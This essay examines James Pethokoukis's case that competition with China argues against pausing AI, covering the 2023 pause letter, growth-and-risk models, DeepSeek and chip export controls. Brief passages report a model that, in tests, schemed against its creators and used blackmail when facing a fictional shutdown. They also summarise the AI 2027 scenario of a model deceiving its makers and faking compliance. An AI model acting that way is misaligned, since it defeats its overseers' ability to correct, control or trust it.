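# James Pethokoukis on the US–China AI race as an argument against slowing down

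## Who Pethokoukis is and why he opposed the 2023 pause

James Pethokoukis is an American economic policy writer who argues that competition with China is a reason for the United States not to halt or heavily restrict the development of artificial intelligence. He is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a centre-right think tank in Washington. The Breakthrough Institute's profile *James Pethokoukis* also lists a podcast for AEI, commentary for CNBC and an earlier column for Reuters Breakingviews. He writes a Substack newsletter called Faster, Please!, and in October 2023 he published *The Conservative Futurist*, a book that sorts people by their attitude to the future instead of by left and right. "Up Wing" is his label for people of any party who favour faster technological progress and economic growth. "Down Wing" people, according to the Washington Examiner's *The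 optimistic conservative’s guide to the future*, see a zero-sum world and dwell on its limits. He borrowed both terms from the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, whose manifesto *Up-Wingers* appeared in 1973. *Accelerating to Where?*, a review in The New Atlantis, praises many of the book's ideas but complains that politics barely matters in the future Pethokoukis imagines. In his writing on AI, by contrast, rivalry between states is a main theme.

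People who cite China as a reason not to slow AI may be making any of three claims. Some mean that it would be bad for the United States, and perhaps for everyone, if China built the most capable AI first. Others predict that China would not stop even if America did. Others mean only that rivalry between the two countries makes a slowdown unlikely, whether or not it would be wise. A person can believe any one of these and reject the other two. When Pethokoukis took up the subject in March 2023, he relied almost entirely on the first claim.

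### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, proposed the pause in its 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier, and it was then the leading frontier model (one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time). In the debates that followed, "pause" means a temporary or indefinite halt to training more capable models, during which companies could still sell and improve their existing systems.

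The signatories said the pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would enforce. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

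The letter did not explain how an outsider would check a training run in Hangzhou, or what American labs should do if Chinese ones declined to join. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) addressed some of this two days later. The institute suggested setting the limit by compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models, because the amount of computation in a training run roughly indicates how powerful the resulting model will be. It replied to the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months is too short for that, and that nobody "wins" by building a system that may be uncontrollable. It also admitted that the governance work it wanted would take longer than six months.

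### "No to the AI Pause"

Pethokoukis answered within days in *No to the AI Pause* (2023). He opens by asking how the pandemic years would have gone if, in the late 2010s, someone had paused research on mRNA, the technology behind the leading Covid vaccines. He also asks whether a pause on atomic weapons research in the 1930s might have kept the Pacific war going into 1946. He notes that in August 1939 Albert Einstein instead signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Nazi Germany might be working on a fission weapon and urging the United States to start work of its own.

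Pethokoukis's vaccine example shows that delay can do real harm even when nobody can see it at the time. But it involves no rival, and it relies on hindsight because he picked a technology that turned out well. The bomb example is closer to the China argument. It also fits a six-month pause, since a first test in January 1946 instead of July 1945 would have meant a longer war. However, Germany, the rival in Einstein's letter, never came near a working weapon. Americans had good reason to fear a German bomb given what they knew in 1939, but because they were wrong about how the race stood, someone who wants to slow AI down could use the same story to argue the opposite.

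Pethokoukis's next reason is economic growth. On the Monday of that week he had written that generative AI might end half a century of weak productivity growth in the United States, and the call for a pause came less than 48 hours later. He wants growth because it would make the country richer, healthier and better able to cope with shocks. He then turns to other countries: "I won't apologize for making geopolitics central to my pro-progress case."

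Pethokoukis relies on Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, for his geopolitical argument, and quotes a passage Schmidt had recently published in *Foreign Affairs*. Schmidt thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, was years or even decades away, but that the first country to develop it would have "a massive advantage". He reasoned that the country could use AGI to build better AGI, and so pull ahead in every other field of science and technology. He compared this advantage to the short period of American nuclear superiority in the late 1940s.

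If AGI speeds up the making of better AGI, a small lead grows by itself, and six months could matter a great deal. But if that process is slow, or if rivals can copy the results, the lead is an ordinary head start. Schmidt's comparison to the American nuclear monopoly is also less alarming than it first looks, because the monopoly lasted four years, and during it Stalin blockaded Berlin and tightened his hold on eastern Europe.

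Schmidt still believes that the first country to reach AGI will gain a great deal. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* quotes him saying that a gap of even a few months "can get amplified". But he has become warier about what follows from this. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in March 2025 he joined Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in warning that a crash programme modelled on the wartime bomb project could backfire. So one can accept the first-mover claim and still doubt that sprinting is the way to reach AGI safely. Pethokoukis returned to the claim in a later post, *AI acceleration*, and again credited Schmidt with it.

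In the last part of the essay, Pethokoukis sets economics and the military aside. He says he is not an AI technologist, and he declines to treat the letter as a ploy by companies that had fallen behind. He objects that the pause embodies the precautionary principle, the rule that a technology should be held back until it is shown to be safe. He fears this rule "will one day push for a permanent pause" that would keep humanity well short of AGI and deprive it of a powerful tool for human flourishing. He closes with Captain Kirk of *Star Trek* telling his officers that risk is their business.

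The fear that a pause would become permanent has some basis. The signatories asked for "at least" six months, and they wanted powerful systems built only once people were confident that the effects would be positive, which set no end date. Their examples of technologies that society has paused include human cloning and human germline modification, which most countries still restrict. But the Future of Life Institute cites the 1970s halt on recombinant DNA experiments, which ended after scientists agreed on rules at a 1975 meeting in Asilomar, California. Biotechnology did very well afterwards. Pethokoukis gives no reason to think that a pause on AI would last like the one on cloning rather than end like the one on recombinant DNA.

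### Which slowdown he was arguing against

The same issue of the newsletter carries an interview with Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Castro said that "under no scenario" would China stop, so other countries would only put themselves at a disadvantage by halting alone. He added that work on AI's risks can continue alongside development, and that a pause would delay AI's use in hospitals and schools. In his own essay, Pethokoukis does not predict what China would do. He asks whether a pause is workable "across companies and countries, including China", and says he has problems with it either way.

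That "either way" matters, because a slowdown by the United States alone (unilateral) and one that China also accepts (mutual) call for different objections.

| | China slows | China keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | Mutual slowdown, which is what the letter's signatories asked for. The fear of a Chinese lead mostly drops out, provided that each side can check on the other. Pethokoukis still objects, because precaution could make the halt permanent. | Unilateral slowdown. Pethokoukis's geopolitical argument applies at full strength, and his worry about permanence applies too. Castro predicts that any American pause would end up here. |
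| US keeps going | The American lead grows. None of Pethokoukis's arguments counts against this. | Both countries keep building. Pethokoukis wants the United States to press on, so he accepts this outcome if China does the same. |

The China argument is an argument against a unilateral pause, the top right-hand cell. The letter called for a mutual pause, so using the argument against it also requires Castro's forecast that such a request would in practice lead to a unilateral one. That worry is reasonable, because the few labs able to train beyond GPT-4 in early 2023 were mostly American. A pause would have bound American companies first, even though the letter called for one that included all key actors.

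If Beijing did agree to a pause, contrary to the forecast, the China argument would lose most of its force, but Pethokoukis would still oppose the pause. He objects to a mutual slowdown because he thinks delay would be harmful and fears the slowdown would become permanent, and neither reason depends on China. Critics who refute the race premise therefore answer only part of his argument. He does favor contact between the AI powers, and in *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence* (Pethokoukis, 2025) he wanted them to talk to each other as soon as possible.

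Nobody paused. Six months later Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives had kept going because their companies were locked in a "race to the bottom" with each other. Rivalry did make a slowdown unlikely, as many of the letter's opponents had expected, but competition among American companies was enough to do that even without competition from China. The failure of the pause also doesn't show that it would have been a bad idea.

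### Is AI a race at all?

A week before the letter, Pethokoukis had argued for acceleration in reply to a Vox article that favored slowing AI down, probably Sigal Samuel's "The case for slowing down AI". If it was that article, he had already encountered the main objection to his premise. According to CSET's *The case for slowing down AI*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in it that the arms-race story is flawed because a race goes to whoever crosses the finish line first, and AI has no finish line.

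The blogger Scott Alexander turned that thought into a dilemma in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023). In the first case, AI is a normal transformative technology, like electricity, cars or computers. No country gained a lasting advantage from those. Edison and Ford got rich, but the balance of power stayed roughly the same, and every developed country now has all three. A country two years behind in AI would have slightly worse AI, much as America's rivals had slightly less stealthy planes after it built the stealth bomber. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't.

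AI would resemble the bomb only in what Alexander calls a fast takeoff, in which an AI that can improve itself crosses some threshold and becomes, perhaps overnight, a superintelligence, far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. A six-month lead could then be decisive. But alignment, making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, would also be most urgent and most difficult, because no one would have time to find and fix mistakes between one version and the next. Alexander complains that people treat AI as just another technology when they discuss safety, but as a race America must win when they discuss delay.

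This argument applies to Pethokoukis. He describes AI as the next major source of productivity growth, which makes it comparable to electricity, but he also borrows from Schmidt the idea of a feedback loop, which makes it more like the nuclear bomb. If he takes the loop seriously, he should explain how the winner would keep control of what it has built, and the 2023 essay doesn't. He could answer that the loop might be real but gradual, fast enough to give a country a lasting lead but slow enough for engineers to keep up. Alexander hardly considers that middle case, where the disagreement becomes difficult to resolve.

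Robert Wright, who writes the Nonzero newsletter, disputed the prediction about Beijing in *Fear not the Chinese bots* (2023). A Microsoft executive had told Vox that China's institutions would never slow down merely because America did. Wright replied that China was already being careful. Its government had just released AI rules that the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein judged much more restrictive than anything under discussion in the West, and an authoritarian government has obvious reasons to fear a technology that helps dissidents and hackers. He conceded that the same fears could push Beijing to speed up work in state laboratories, and that the rules might be meant to keep research under central control. He was right to concede this, because strict rules on what a chatbot may tell the public don't stop a company from training a bigger model.

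Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's main AI plan, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and is about spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards general AI, and the state has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute. The article argues against the race story, and one of the people behind the research, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, signed the 2023 letter. But it also reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, though with far less money than their American rivals. This evidence weakens the claim that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI, but it tells us less about whether those companies would stop if American ones did.

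Wright's other argument is that America could lose its rivalry with China by rushing ahead, if the result is mass unemployment and armies of partisan bots while China watches and stays stable. He thinks this is more likely than invasion or economic strangulation. This is a fair point about what "losing" could mean, but he supports it with a scenario, not with evidence that a slower America would cope better.

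The best reply to the sceptics came from Pradyumna Prasad and Nicholas Welch in *AI Race* (2023), an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. They agree that AI has no finish line but say it is still a race. A marathon is a definite race, in which only the finish counts and the result is permanent. The naval contest between Britain and Germany before 1914 was an indefinite race, in which neither side could win for good but falling behind at any moment was dangerous. They think AI is an indefinite race too, because the gap in national output could widen year after year if China gets economically transformative AI first, and output wins long wars. In the Second World War the Allies wore down better-equipped enemies by outproducing them, and American car factories helped to build the tanks and planes.

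Welch and Prasad's other reason is the risk to Taiwan. Leaders who think their advantage is temporary can feel they must act now or never. Welch and Prasad call this "temporal claustrophobia", a phrase from an earlier ChinaTalk interview. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders expected their position to get worse. If an American pause let China catch up for a while, Xi Jinping might fear losing his chance to take Taiwan and act against it.

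This argument answers Toner's objection and weakens half of Alexander's dilemma, because it gives a reason to care about relative position even without a fast takeoff. It is a weaker case against the six-month pause the letter proposed. In an indefinite race a lost lead can be won back, so a six-month delay should do little harm unless the two countries are already nearly level. The car example also counts against Schmidt's argument. Karl Benz, a German, built one of the first cars, but this did Germany little good against Detroit because the advantage depended on how many cars a country could make. The pause would have left companies free to use existing AI throughout the economy. The naval race also includes a mutual slowdown among rivals, since the great powers agreed to cap their battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty after the First World War.

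Prasad and Welch also qualify their argument, writing that the United States should extend its lead "unless existential safety concerns regarding AI development become overwhelming". The people who signed the letter thought that point was close enough to justify pausing to assess the risk. Prasad and Welch do not say what would count as overwhelming or who should decide. In March 2023, Pethokoukis named no danger sign that would have changed his mind.

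## His case against a preemptive pause in 2025

In 2023 Pethokoukis argued that a pause would reduce American growth and perhaps end the country's lead over China. In 2025 he added a bolder claim in his post *AI acceleration*, that slowing down could itself make a catastrophe more likely. Personal Learnings' index of his newsletter, *Faster, Please!*, dates the post to 15 January 2025. By May he was arguing against what he calls a "preemptive pause", meaning policies that in effect halt AI progress for an indeterminate time before a decisive danger sign appears.

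### Aschenbrenner's two arguments

The January post combines two works by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In one of them, *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page analysis from the summer of 2024, he predicted AGI by the late 2020s. He expected automated AI researchers to then speed up their own field so much that superintelligence could soon follow, giving whoever had it first a decisive military advantage. He thought security at American labs was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model. He also feared that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent. Pethokoukis likens this to a global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls a "world in chains" in *The Precipice*.

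The other work is an economics paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), on whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define such a catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, and they conclude that faster progress usually makes it less likely in the long run. Pethokoukis therefore favors speed both because a rival might win and because going faster is safer in the paper's model. He tells policymakers that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all."

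The two works fit together less well than he suggests. The paper leaves out China and treats humanity as a single civilisation with a single planner. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner thinks a tight race with China is the most dangerous situation, because each side would rush for fear of the other. He wants America to have a lead partly so that it has time to slow down for safety. A two-year lead would let it "cash in" some of that time to get safety right, for example by stopping for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, while a two-month lead would leave no margin. The 2023 letter also asked for a six-month pause. Pethokoukis passes on the warning about racing but leaves out the plan to slow down later, so his readers could miss that Aschenbrenner's argument about China is partly about when to slow down.

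### How going faster could be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from the fact that the world is already dangerous. In their simplest model, each year carries some chance of catastrophe, called the hazard rate, which depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity passes through every level of technology on the way up, and the total risk it picks up is

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

where δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology passes through that level. The chance of surviving for good is e^(−X). Because speed is in the denominator, going twice as fast through a dangerous stretch halves the risk from that stretch. Standing still is the worst choice, since even a small yearly risk adds up to certain disaster if it never ends. They imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower there, but people would have to live through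 the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough replays of the century they would presumably not survive one.

The first mechanism gives no reason to expect that technology will ever become safe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that anyone who accelerated on this basis alone would be acting on "blind hope". So they add a second, in which a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. While society is poor, an extra dollar matters a great deal, and the planner accepts dangerous technologies as they arrive. As society grows richer, the extra dollar matters less and staying alive is worth more, so the planner comes to spend heavily on safety. Risk therefore rises and then falls, which they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar pattern in pollution. Growth makes the low-risk period arrive sooner.

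The result depends on γ, a parameter that measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1, and many macroeconomic estimates suggest it is. In the illustrative simulation, γ is 1.5, the yearly risk today is about 0.1%, and the risk starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity then has roughly a 65% chance of lasting survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. That would be a large gain for anyone who cares about the distant future, but a modest increase in danger from haste would cancel it.

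### What haste does to each step

Pethokoukis explains the first mechanism with an example in *AI acceleration*. If developing AI safely takes ten steps, he writes, taking them in five years instead of 20 reduces the total time exposed to risk. Whether that makes people safer depends on where the risk comes from. The table below uses invented percentages to illustrate the total risk on each path.

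| Source of the risk | Ten steps in 5 years | Ten steps in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every year that passes | 4.9% | 18.2% |
| 1% for every step, at any speed | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 1% for every careful step, 3% for every hasty one | 26.3% | 9.6% |

Pethokoukis has the top row in mind. In the middle row speed makes no difference, and in the bottom row hurrying nearly triples the danger. The real situation is probably a mix. If there is a 1% risk each year in addition to the risk from each step, the slow path has a total risk of about 26%, and the fast path is safer only if its risk per step stays below about 2.5%.

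The race argument works in this model only if haste adds less danger to each step than the shorter journey removes. Someone who worries mainly about nuclear war or pandemics, which AI might help prevent, has some reason to believe this. It is much harder to believe when the danger comes from the step itself, as in training a system that may resist control. Aschenbrenner's own description of a neck-and-neck race, in which both sides abandon caution, belongs in the bottom row.

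Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that without a policy response, faster progress can raise, lower or have no effect on "transition risk", their term for the danger from introducing new technologies. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier version of the model, gave the intuition for the case where speed has no effect: faster growth shortens the period of risk but makes the risk higher while it lasts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy makes speed more likely to help, because a single safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, whereas some safety equipment must be installed in every lab. A general method of alignment would be like wastewater monitoring, while checking each new model before release is more like equipping each lab.

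The paper also assumes that all technologies speed up together. Without that assumption, it gives an example in which safety improves on a fixed timetable while the dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero. A race to build more capable AI could easily go that way if alignment research doesn't keep up. This seems to me the most serious gap between the paper and how Pethokoukis uses it.

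In the revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) are more careful about speed. They find that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". But according to a passage from the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases transition risk if danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, so there can be a speed beyond which going faster is more dangerous. This is a good argument against stopping technology forever, but it doesn't establish whether AI development in 2025 was above or below the safest speed.

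### Jones's more cautious answer

Pethokoukis also reports a contrary result. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Chad Jones considers when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. He finds that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about pushing AI forward for economic gain, and that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. He makes an exception if AI helps people live longer, because the benefit is then of the same kind as the possible loss.

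Jones's caution and the second mechanism in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model both rest on the assumption that extra consumption soon loses its value. If so, rich people will pay a lot for safety, but they also have little reason to risk their lives to become even richer. Pethokoukis uses the first implication and mentions the second in a parenthesis.

On 12 March, Pethokoukis (2025) returned to Jones in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, which reports Jones's later estimate that governments should spend at least 1% of economic output a year on AI safety, and ideally around 16%. One percent of American output is roughly $300 billion. The same post puts AI safety spending in 2020 at $50 million, though Pethokoukis adds that it had surely grown since. Even if rich societies spend more on safety, they had barely begun to spend on AI safety.

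That post mainly discusses *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in which the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid transformative AI unless it was almost completely safe. Pethokoukis objects that small changes to unprovable assumptions about risk and the future would change the advice. He is right, but the model he had praised in January is also sensitive to such changes. His better objection is that the world already faces pandemics, nuclear weapons and asteroids, and advanced AI might help with them. He ends by saying that a federally funded "moonshot" on AI safety might be warranted, and that the practical course is to proceed carefully and adjust.

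### "Cold War lessons" and the choice in AI 2027

Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4, prompted his next essay on the subject, *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, on 23 May 2025. The model could work on tasks for hours without help. In tests, Pethokoukis reports, it fabricated documents, schemed against its creators and resorted to blackmail when faced with a fictional shutdown. He found it impressive but "a little bit unnerving".

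It reminded him of AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors about the path to superintelligence. In the scenario's October 2027, the most advanced model deceives its makers, fakes compliance and secretly plans to model its successor on itself. A committee of officials and company leaders must decide whether to stop and reassess. In the "Race" ending, the committee continues and AI eventually replaces humanity, while in the "Slowdown" ending it slows progress just enough to keep control. Pethokoukis asked ChatGPT and Claude where the new model belonged on this timeline, and they placed it between September 2025 and early 2026. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, but he concluded that there was still some time before that decision.

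Vice President J.D. Vance had also read AI 2027. When the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know and wondered, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" If it didn't, he feared, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. His doubt about whether China would stop was enough to make him unsure that America could. Pethokoukis reasons similarly when he says that the Slowdown ending would be hard to achieve, given the economic and security incentives to keep racing. Even if he is right about what governments are likely to do, it doesn't follow that they should do it.

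His own position has an awkward admission in it. As far as he knows, Pethokoukis writes, there is "no proven method for aligning an agent that is smarter than us", especially one with a motive to resist control. He supports research on the problem, including with public money. But he wants American companies to keep pushing forward, and he asks Washington for

- federal rules that override the patchwork of state laws
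- faster permits for data centres and nuclear reactors
- regulation of particular uses, covering fraud, safety and discrimination, in place of limits on how companies train models.

A year later, Pethokoukis (2026) still held this view, arguing in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* that Anthropic's Mythos model had changed the political debate but not the right answer.

Someone who knows of no way to align a superhuman agent can still oppose a pause, provided that no such agent is near. Pethokoukis thinks the choice in AI 2027 might be two years away, or ten, or might not come until the next century. (In July 2026 he was also unpersuaded by the economics of a later scenario, AI 2040.) But if a pause in May 2025 would have been preemptive, a pause at some later point would not be, and he doesn't say how anyone would recognise that point. The alarming sign in AI 2027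 is a model that deceives its makers, and his essay opens with a model that had schemed against its makers in a test. Scheming by a limited model in a fictional test is less serious than real deception by a superhuman one, but regulating only how people use AI leaves the government with few ways to act on a warning that appears during training.

### Talking to China, and the imaginary gaps

Pethokoukis wants America to prepare for AI crises as well as race. He wants governments to rehearse scenarios like AI 2027, as they once wargamed nuclear crises, and he suggests a televised exercise in which politicians, judges and military leaders play out an AGI emergency. Above all, he wants current and potential AI powers to start talking, so that each learns what the others believe about AGI and how they might act if it arrived. Aschenbrenner thinks a safety treaty is "fanciful" because either side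 could too easily break out of it and race ahead. The talks Pethokoukis proposes would be less demanding than a treaty, since neither side would have to give anything up.

His case for them comes from the Cold War. Nikita Khrushchev could not sleep for several days after his first nuclear briefing in 1953, and Eisenhower and Truman were just as frightened of atomic war. Yet this shared fear did not help the two sides understand each other. Pethokoukis draws on his AEI colleague Kyle Balzer's study of the strategist James Schlesinger, who complained that American analysts assumed Soviet planners thought as they did. Still fearful of another Pearl Harbor, the United States rushed to build bombers and long-range missiles to close gaps that Balzer calls "presumed, though imaginary". The Soviets, who remembered the German invasion of 1941, had built "skimpy" intercontinental forces and focused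 on shorter-range weapons aimed at Europe.

Pethokoukis takes this as a reason to study one's rival, but it is also a reason to doubt that China is racing. If American officials once saw a Soviet sprint because they would have sprinted themselves, they could also wrongly assume that Beijing is sprinting toward AGI. Pethokoukis does not apply this lesson to his advice that American companies should keep pushing forward.

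Pethokoukis could reply that believing in the gaps helped America stay ahead until the mid-1960s, and that it may be better to overestimate a rival than to underestimate one and fall behind. But a mistaken missile race mostly cost money, though it may also have frightened Moscow. A mistaken AI race would also add danger with every hurried step, so the reply works only if that danger is small. Talks could help establish whether China is racing at all, though a secretive government might not answer honestly.

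### The Iran strike

A month later, on 23 June, Pethokoukis returned to the simplest part of his case, that it is bad to come second. *Strike on Iran shows why US doesn't want to lose the AI race* (Pethokoukis, 2025) opens with Israel's F-35 stealth fighters overcoming Iran's air defences within days. American B-2 bombers then flew from Missouri to drop 30,000-pound "bunker buster" bombs on Iranian nuclear sites, apparently undetected by Iran's missile systems. Pethokoukis asks readers to imagine a far wider military gap, created by AI closer to superintelligence.

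The strike shows what it is like to be on the wrong side of a large technological gap, but it is weaker evidence of how large a gap a lead in AI would create. In 2023, Scott Alexander used the stealth bomber to make the opposite point, that rivals without it merely had somewhat worse planes. Aschenbrenner's example in Situational Awareness is the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He puts the technological lead behind that victory at 20 to 30 years. His argument that a lead of a year or two could have the same effect depends on superintelligence compressing decades of military research into that time.

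China also differs from Iran in that it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could find and disable even hidden submarines and mobile launchers before they fired. If he is right, coming second would be as dangerous as Pethokoukis fears, but American leaders would also have to worry about what Beijing might do if it learned that such a system was close.

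## DeepSeek and the debate over chip exports

On 20 January 2025, five days after Pethokoukis published *AI acceleration*, DeepSeek, an AI lab in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The release gave Americans reason to doubt how large their lead in AI was. Will Rinehart (2025) noted in *AI's Emerging Paradox* that R1 appeared just hours before Donald Trump's inauguration.

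### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a more conventional chatbot model it had released in December. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained the untuned version of V3 on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming, and rewarded it for getting them right. The engineers supplied no human examples of good reasoning at this stage. Accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Further training made the output easier to read and more useful outside mathematics. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the contest, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, though o1 did better on graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1 and build on it.

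On 27 January the share price of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, fell 18%, cutting the company's market value by $589 billion, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Investors had assumed that only a handful of firms could afford to compete at the frontier and that all would need huge numbers of Nvidia's best chips. DeepSeek had used the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. If the H800 was good enough, other firms may have ordered more of the best chips than they needed.

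### What the $5.6 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, a figure that caused much of the alarm. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of H800 time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Nearly all of the total, $5.328 million, was for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. DeepSeek states that the figure leaves out earlier research and the trial runs it used to test designs and data.

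The $5.5 million figure also leaves out the cost of the 2,048-chip cluster that DeepSeek owned and used to train V3. The blog post *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday* points out that assembling the cluster cost far more than that, before counting the engineers' pay. The figure doesn't cover R1 either, though people often quoted it as R1's price. DeepSeek later put the extra training for R1 at $294,000, again pricing chip time at $2 an hour.

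The $5.6 million is roughly what it would cost to rent the chips for V3's final training run, if you already knew exactly what to do. That is still impressive. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar or lower quality that took 30.84 million chip-hours, about eleven times as many as V3, on better chips.

### Pethokoukis's answer to the panic

On 28 January, in *DeepSeek drama*, Pethokoukis (2025) argued for calm on economic grounds. He correctly attributed the $5.6 million to V3 and called it DeepSeek's claim. He added that some on Wall Street wanted more clarity about the cost and were far from ready to declare the AI spending boom over. In his subtitle he predicted that efficiency gains would "drive higher, not lower, total spending", citing historical precedent and the Jevons paradox. The paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, an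 English economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal by making steam worth using for many more jobs.

Cheaper AI doesn't guarantee higher spending, though. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI tasks a month at $10 each, and the price then falls to $1. Its $10,000 bill will rise only if it runs more than ten times as many tasks. With five times as many, the bill falls to $5,000, and with thirty times as many, it rises to $30,000. If the price fell because each task uses a tenth of the chip time, demand for Nvidia's chips also rises only if the number of tasks grows more than tenfold.

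There were reasons to expect growth on that scale. A lab that learns to train a model with a tenth of the computation can keep its chips and train a much better model, and people can use cheaper AI for work that nobody would have paid for at the old price. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also invoked Jevons. CSET reported soon afterwards that Nvidia's shares had largely recovered and that the major developers had not scaled back their plans for more compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes Google, Microsoft and similar companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. In August 2026 Pethokoukis still described capital as "pouring in".

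His forecast about spending was right. It is harder to show that the Jevons paradox was the reason, because the companies were also competing to train larger models and might have spent as much without DeepSeek. Companies also build data centres for the use they expect in the future, so construction can grow faster than demand.

Others saw the same news as a story about national rivalry. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, his colleague Alex Rampell (2025) explained that Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, had frightened the US government into a crash programme that put Americans on the moon twelve years later. But American labs could read DeepSeek's papers and copy its methods within weeks, whereas the Soviets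 didn't share the plans for their rocket.

Pethokoukis had centred his case against the 2023 pause on geopolitics, but here he led with spending. He did use the rivalry in May 2026, when he imagined a Chinese firm launching the first powerful chatbot (Pethokoukis 2026, *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*). DeepSeek's success makes an American pause riskier, because a rival is close behind. But if a rival can catch up this cheaply, partly by building on published American research, then being first is worth less than Schmidt supposed.

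### How chip controls are meant to work

The United States can also try to keep its lead by holding China back, mainly through export controls, which are government limits on selling technology abroad. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and serving it to millions of people takes many more. American companies design the best of these chips, and the factories that make them depend on machines from the United States and a few allies. If Washington restricts both the chips and the machines, Chinese labs can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer customers, even if their researchers are just as good.

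CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* treats R1 as a challenge to the assumption behind this policy. The challenge is weaker than it looked in January 2025. DeepSeek's H800s were legal when Nvidia began selling them, and Washington didn't restrict them until late 2023, so V3 shows what a good lab can do when export rules have gaps. A couple of thousand chips can also be enough for one efficient training run but far too few to supply a country with AI. DeepSeek's founder said the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. Tim Fist quoted the remark in testimony to the House science committee, where he called controls the main and "perhaps only" obstacle to Chinese parity in AI.

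American policy has changed direction several times:

- **October 2022.** The Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with the H800, and after Washington tightened the rules in 2023, with the H20. Lennart Heim, then of RAND, described the pattern on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*: the government draws a line and "new chips get created right below" it.
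- **April to August 2025.** The Trump administration banned the H20 in April and CSET recorded its reversal in July. By August, as Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) discussed, the government was allowing sales in return for a 15% fee.
- **December 2025.** Trump approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, with a 25% fee. A speaker at a briefing by the Council on Foreign Relations, or CFR, called it six times better than the best chip then available to China.
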